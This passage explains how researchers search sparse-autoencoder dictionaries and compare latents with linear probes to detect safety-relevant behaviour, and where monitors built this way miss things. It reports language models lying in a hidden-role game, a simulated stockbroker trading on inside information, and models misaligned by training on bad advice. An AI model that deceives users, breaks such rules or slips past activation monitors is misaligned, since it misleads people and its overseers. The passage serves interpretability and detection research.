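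One team used the same ranking step as the search described above, but started from a difference in activations between two models instead of a latent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on bad medical advice, then subtracted each original model's average activation just before an answer from that of the retrained model. They ranked all 131,072 decoder directions in a dictionary by cosine similarity to this difference and kept the top 200. After reading labels and steering on 32 multiple-choice questions, they selected ten latents for each model. Llama's ten included one for evil personas and one for psychological manipulation.

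Setting the ten latents to zero in a single layer substantially reduced the rate of misaligned answers but did not eliminate them. Many of these latents also became stronger, though less so, when the team trained the models on good medical advice. A high similarity to the difference may therefore partly reflect effects that any extra training would have, which is a reason to include a harmlessly trained model as a control.

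## How well does the neighbourhood search work?

No published study seems to report how many relevant latents a neighbourhood search finds, or how many of the latents it returns are relevant. But researchers have tested safety-related latents found in other ways, and have measured gaps in dictionaries and errors in labels. Their results suggest that a search can find latents worth investigating but will often miss relevant ones.

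### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of the returned latents that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant latents that the search returns:

precision = relevant latents returned / all latents returned

recall = relevant latents returned / all relevant latents in the dictionary

This differs from the neighbour recall of a flat map, which measures how many true neighbours stay close on the map, whether or not they are relevant.

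Suppose 40 latents in a dictionary affect whether a model deceives its users, and someone ranks the dictionary's latents by similarity to one of those 40. The table shows what they might find as they read further down the list.

| Latents read | Relevant latents found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 12 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 18 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

Even the last row is far better than chance. If the dictionary has 65,536 latents, 200 random ones would include only 0.12 relevant latents on average. But the search would miss 22 of the 40 relevant latents, which may not matter to someone who needs a few for steering but matters a great deal to someone who wants to conclude that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive.

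*SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports precision and recall for individual latents, not for neighbourhood searches. It uses artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, pairs each latent with the feature it matches best, and measures how reliably the latent fires when that feature is present. The benchmark could also score a search, because it arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees of 85, in which broad features branch into narrower ones. One could start from a latent matched to one feature and count how many of its neighbours match features from the same tree.

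### A test on a real model

Researchers can measure precision on a real model fairly easily by testing every latent that the search returns. Recall is harder to measure because nobody knows how many relevant latents there are. Random sampling would hardly help, since 1,000 random latents from the dictionary above would include 0.6 relevant ones on average.

One solution is to combine several methods. Different people would search the same dictionary for the same behaviour, using neighbours, labels, contrasting prompts and attribution, and each would submit 200 candidates. Someone who doesn't know where the candidates came from would then steer the model with each one. A candidate might count as relevant if it changes the rate of deceptive answers by at least 10 percentage points and the answers stay coherent.

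The overlap between two methods can be used to estimate how many relevant latents both missed. Suppose the neighbour search finds 18 relevant latents, the prompts find 20, and 9 appear in both sets. The prompts therefore find half of the neighbour search's 18. If they also find half of all the relevant latents, the total is 40, and the recall of the neighbour search is 18/40, or 0.45. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate assumes that the two methods find latents independently. If both tend to find the same easy ones, the true total is higher than estimated and the recall is lower.

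The test would need many behaviours, with several starting latents for each, because a single search could succeed or fail by luck.

### Concepts without a latent

A search cannot return a latent that the dictionary lacks. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, had latents for only about 60 per cent of the London boroughs, although the model could name dozens of streets in many of them. If a dictionary covers 60 per cent of the relevant concepts, with one latent each, a search with a recall of 0.45 finds 27 per cent of the concepts.

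The 60 per cent figure also depends on how Templeton and colleagues looked for latents. They gave the model a short prompt ending with a concept's name, took the five latents most active on the last token, and had Claude 3 Sonnet label them. A person then judged whether any label identified that concept. A latent for a borough would count as missing if it ranked sixth or had a vague label.

Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues estimate that to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents, roughly 85 times as many as their largest one has. Some concepts that matter most for safety may be this rare. For instance, few texts describe an AI system hiding a mistake from the people who check its work.

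Choosing the autoencoder's training data may help. A commenter on *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* trained an autoencoder only on chess data, using a model further trained on chess, and reports that all its latents concerned chess. The commenter recommends training on many texts that contain the concept of interest, which requires knowing in advance what to look for.

### Latents that write but seldom fire

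A latent can have the right decoder direction and still be useless as a detector. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains how this can happen in a TopK autoencoder. Training may give a latent a decoder direction that matches a concept, but when the concept is present, other latents are almost always the K active ones, so the matching latent rarely activates.

The paper tests whether latents whose decoder directions match their target directions more closely also have more specific effects when removed. Across two autoencoders, the correlation between the two measures was 0.66, so one accounts for about 43 per cent of the variance in the other. Differences between the two autoencoders could account for part of this correlation.

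Steering alone would not expose such a latent, because it adds the decoder direction whether or not the encoder would have activated the latent. The latent could therefore pass a steering test but never activate when someone is monitoring it. Dead latents are the extreme case. Among the neighbours of some Gemma latents, Michaud and colleagues found dead near-duplicates that had not activated on more than 250 million tokens.

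### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

A name such as "Golden Gate Bridge" may fit only a latent's strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that this matters more for monitoring than for steering. Steering usually pushes a latent far above its normal activity, where the name fits well, but a monitor also has to deal with weak activations.

The post gives the example of shutting down an AI system when its code-error latent fires too much. Suppose this latent fires strongly on 500 tokens, 450 of which contain errors, and weakly on another 9,500, 475 of which contain errors. An alarm that responds to any activity would be right only 9 per cent of the time. Responding only to strong activity would raise this to 90 per cent, but the alarm would miss more than half of the errors on which the latent fires, as well as any on which it is silent.

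Templeton and colleagues say they had difficulty measuring how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge latent had the highest average activity of any latent in every language. For a broader test, the post suggests finding every mention of the bridge in a large collection of text and plotting the latent's activity on each.

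A commenter replied that strong activations should count for more, because removing them does more damage to the model's predictions. If strong activations in the code-error example are ten times as large as weak ones, errors account for 34 per cent of the latent's total activity, rather than 9 per cent. The commenter also suggested that a model might represent deception through weak activity in several latents whose labels describe something else. Anyone choosing candidates by label would reject all of them.

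### Text about lying and models that lie

Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A deception latent might fire on novels about con artists but not when the model deceives someone. Its neighbours would then probably concern fraud, disguise and betrayal in texts, and might not include any of the latents involved in the model's own lies.

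*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested deception latents with a game in which players secretly belong to rival teams. Each model read an invented record of earlier rounds and learned that it was the hidden leader of one team. The other players then demanded to know which team it was on, and an honest answer would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once, although each had only 2 to 30 trials.

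The researchers then examined Gemma Scope latents with labels related to deception. The latents for deception and betrayal, for deception and manipulation, for political falsehoods, and for misinformation in the news did not fire during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. If the secrecy latent and the betrayal latent belong to the same dictionary, anyone could calculate their cosine similarity to see whether a neighbour search from one would have found the other. The paper does not report this.

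DeLeeuw and colleagues turned more than 100 deception-related latents in Llama 3.3 70B up or down, and none of these changes stopped the model from lying about its team. By contrast, suppressing latents about bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. An appendix describes one latent that could induce lying.

These results are a serious warning about choosing latents by label, but they don't show that the dictionaries lack latents for strategic lying. Setting an inactive latent to zero has no effect. The model might also represent a false statement in a game as a bluff or role-play, so the relevant latents could have labels about games. A neighbour search from the secrecy latent would have been a useful addition because it doesn't depend on labels.

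Latents for a topic can still influence behaviour. Templeton and colleagues describe a latent that responds to discussions of gender imbalance in professions, and increasing its activation made Claude 3 Sonnet's output more biased. The model normally completed a sentence about a nurse with a mixture of "he" and "she". When the researchers held the latent at five times its maximum activation, its completions favoured female pronouns and described nursing as a historically female-dominated profession.

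Experiments that artificially set a latent's value show how it can affect the model's output, but not how the model normally behaves. When the researchers held a latent for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum activation, the model alternated between racist abuse and self-hatred. They note that this does not mean the model would produce racist text in normal operation.

### Nearby opposites and distant relatives

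Honesty and deceit concern the same subject, so their latents could be neighbours. Suppose each decoder direction has length 1 and consists of a shared part of length t and a part that points in opposite ways for the two latents. If these parts are at right angles, the cosine similarity of the two latents is

t² − (1 − t²) = 2t² − 1

The cosine similarity is 0.62 when t is 0.9, but −0.28 when t is 0.6. The two latents could therefore be close neighbours or point in partly opposite directions, depending on how much of each direction represents the shared subject. No published study seems to have measured this for honesty and deceit. In the image model DINOv2, the latents for black and white shirts were almost opposite, which corresponds to a small t.

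Finding an honesty latent near a deception latent can be useful, since activating an honesty latent made Claude 3 Sonnet tell the truth about a word it had claimed to forget. But a monitor that sums the activity of all the latents in the neighbourhood would count honest statements as signs of deceit. Steering with each latent in both directions would help distinguish the honesty latents from the deception latents.

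A relevant latent may also be far from every starting latent. In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues used 149 prompts that gave a simulated stockbroker the chance to trade on inside information. They sorted the answers by whether the model made the trade, identified it without making it, or did neither. Plots of latent activity separated the trades from the refusals. The labelled latents that differed most between these two groups concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A search starting from a deception latent would probably not reach a latent for quantity fields.

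However, these latents may reflect the wording of the prompts rather than a decision to break the rules. The researchers describe sorting the answers of the 70-billion-parameter model, but the labelled latents come from an 8-billion-parameter model. If they used the same sorting for both, the smaller model's latents were distinguishing between texts rather than between its own decisions. The researchers also don't report accuracy on new prompts.

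### Comparison with linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations from examples labelled for a concept. It learns a direction p and an offset c, and detects the concept in an activation x when p · x + c is above zero. Like a latent, a probe gives researchers a direction in the model, but they have to specify the concept in advance.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well the two methods detected whether a user's request to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had a harmful purpose. They trained on 4,046 prompts. Some contained jailbreaks, which are phrases designed to get past a model's safeguards. Others contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as counting the words. To test whether each method still worked on unfamiliar data, they used a second set of 3,850 prompts from different sources, with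 different jailbreaks.

The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent did much worse and could not fit the training prompts. Since the researchers used the labels to choose that latent, a neighbourhood search of the same dictionary could hardly have found a much better one for this task.

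About 20 latents together could fit the training prompts, but they did worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. A group like this can be hard to find through neighbours. If a concept's direction is an equal sum of 20 latents at right angles to one another, each has a cosine similarity of 1/√20, or 0.22, to the concept and 0 to the other latents. A search from one of these latents would therefore miss the rest, though a search from the concept's direction, which a probe might approximate, could rank all 20 highly.

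The dictionary was missing some information altogether. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activations. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half the gap between latents and probes, so better coverage helps, but adding the harmful prompts to its training data made no significant difference.

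Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or the dictionary may have failed to learn it cleanly. The latents may represent misleading patterns in the training prompts just as well as they represent harmful intent. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Other comparisons mostly gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues found that latents sometimes did better on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research also found linear probes better than latents at detecting deceptive behaviour. They mention one exception, an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse in which latents had a slight advantage.

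### What a probe would not look for

The main argument for dictionaries is that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. A probe needs examples of a known concept, whereas an autoencoder learns its latents without labels.

Smith and colleagues saw this benefit while preparing their own comparison. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. They then noticed that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while some harmless ones were questions. A probe could have learned this shortcut unnoticed. The researchers corrected this and similar flaws before comparing the methods, so the dictionary probably improved the probe's results too. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods, such as reading the ordinary texts that a probe scores most highly, could also reveal such flaws.

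The argument supports exploring a dictionary in general more than it supports searching by neighbours. A neighbourhood search can reveal an unexpected concept only if that concept's latent has a direction similar to that of the starting latent.

Dictionaries also have newer competitors for this kind of discovery. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. More accurate descriptions make the activation easier to rebuild, so the method needs no labelled concepts or fixed list of latents. The rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

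The researchers tested this tool in an auditing task, where an AI agent investigates a model that other researchers have deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool were better at finding the root cause of the misalignment than agents using baseline methods. They could also succeed without seeing the data that caused it, unlike agents in earlier work.

The tool also helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers into English. A search of latents near "deception" or "harm" would probably not have found this. The descriptions can contain false details, so the researchers checked their conclusions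 by other methods.

### Practice at the end of 2026

After their comparison, Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool, particularly for investigating unexplained behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the same Google DeepMind team described a wider change from trying to reverse-engineer models to working directly on practical safety problems. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gives the example of research on models that recognise when they are being tested. The successful method subtracted the activations on one prompt from those on another, which requires no dictionary.

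Anthropic has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that its interpretability team used to focus on breaking models down completely into understandable parts, but now gives more attention to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Another is the need to investigate real incidents of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey reports that tools for translating activations into text are proving practical and support monitors Anthropic already uses, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

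Research on dictionaries continues, and in June 2026 Anthropic published preliminary work on a new variety, turn-averaged sparse autoencoders. But none of the 2026 studies discussed here reports finding a safety-relevant latent by ranking another latent's neighbours.

Dictionaries may not be necessary at all. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers can study neurons directly because most individual neurons in modern networks are understandable. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that ordinary design improvements raise the interpretable share to between 99 and 100 per cent. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, researchers could still run neighbourhood searches, because each neuron also writes a fixed direction into the network and neurons could be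 ranked by cosine similarity in the same way.
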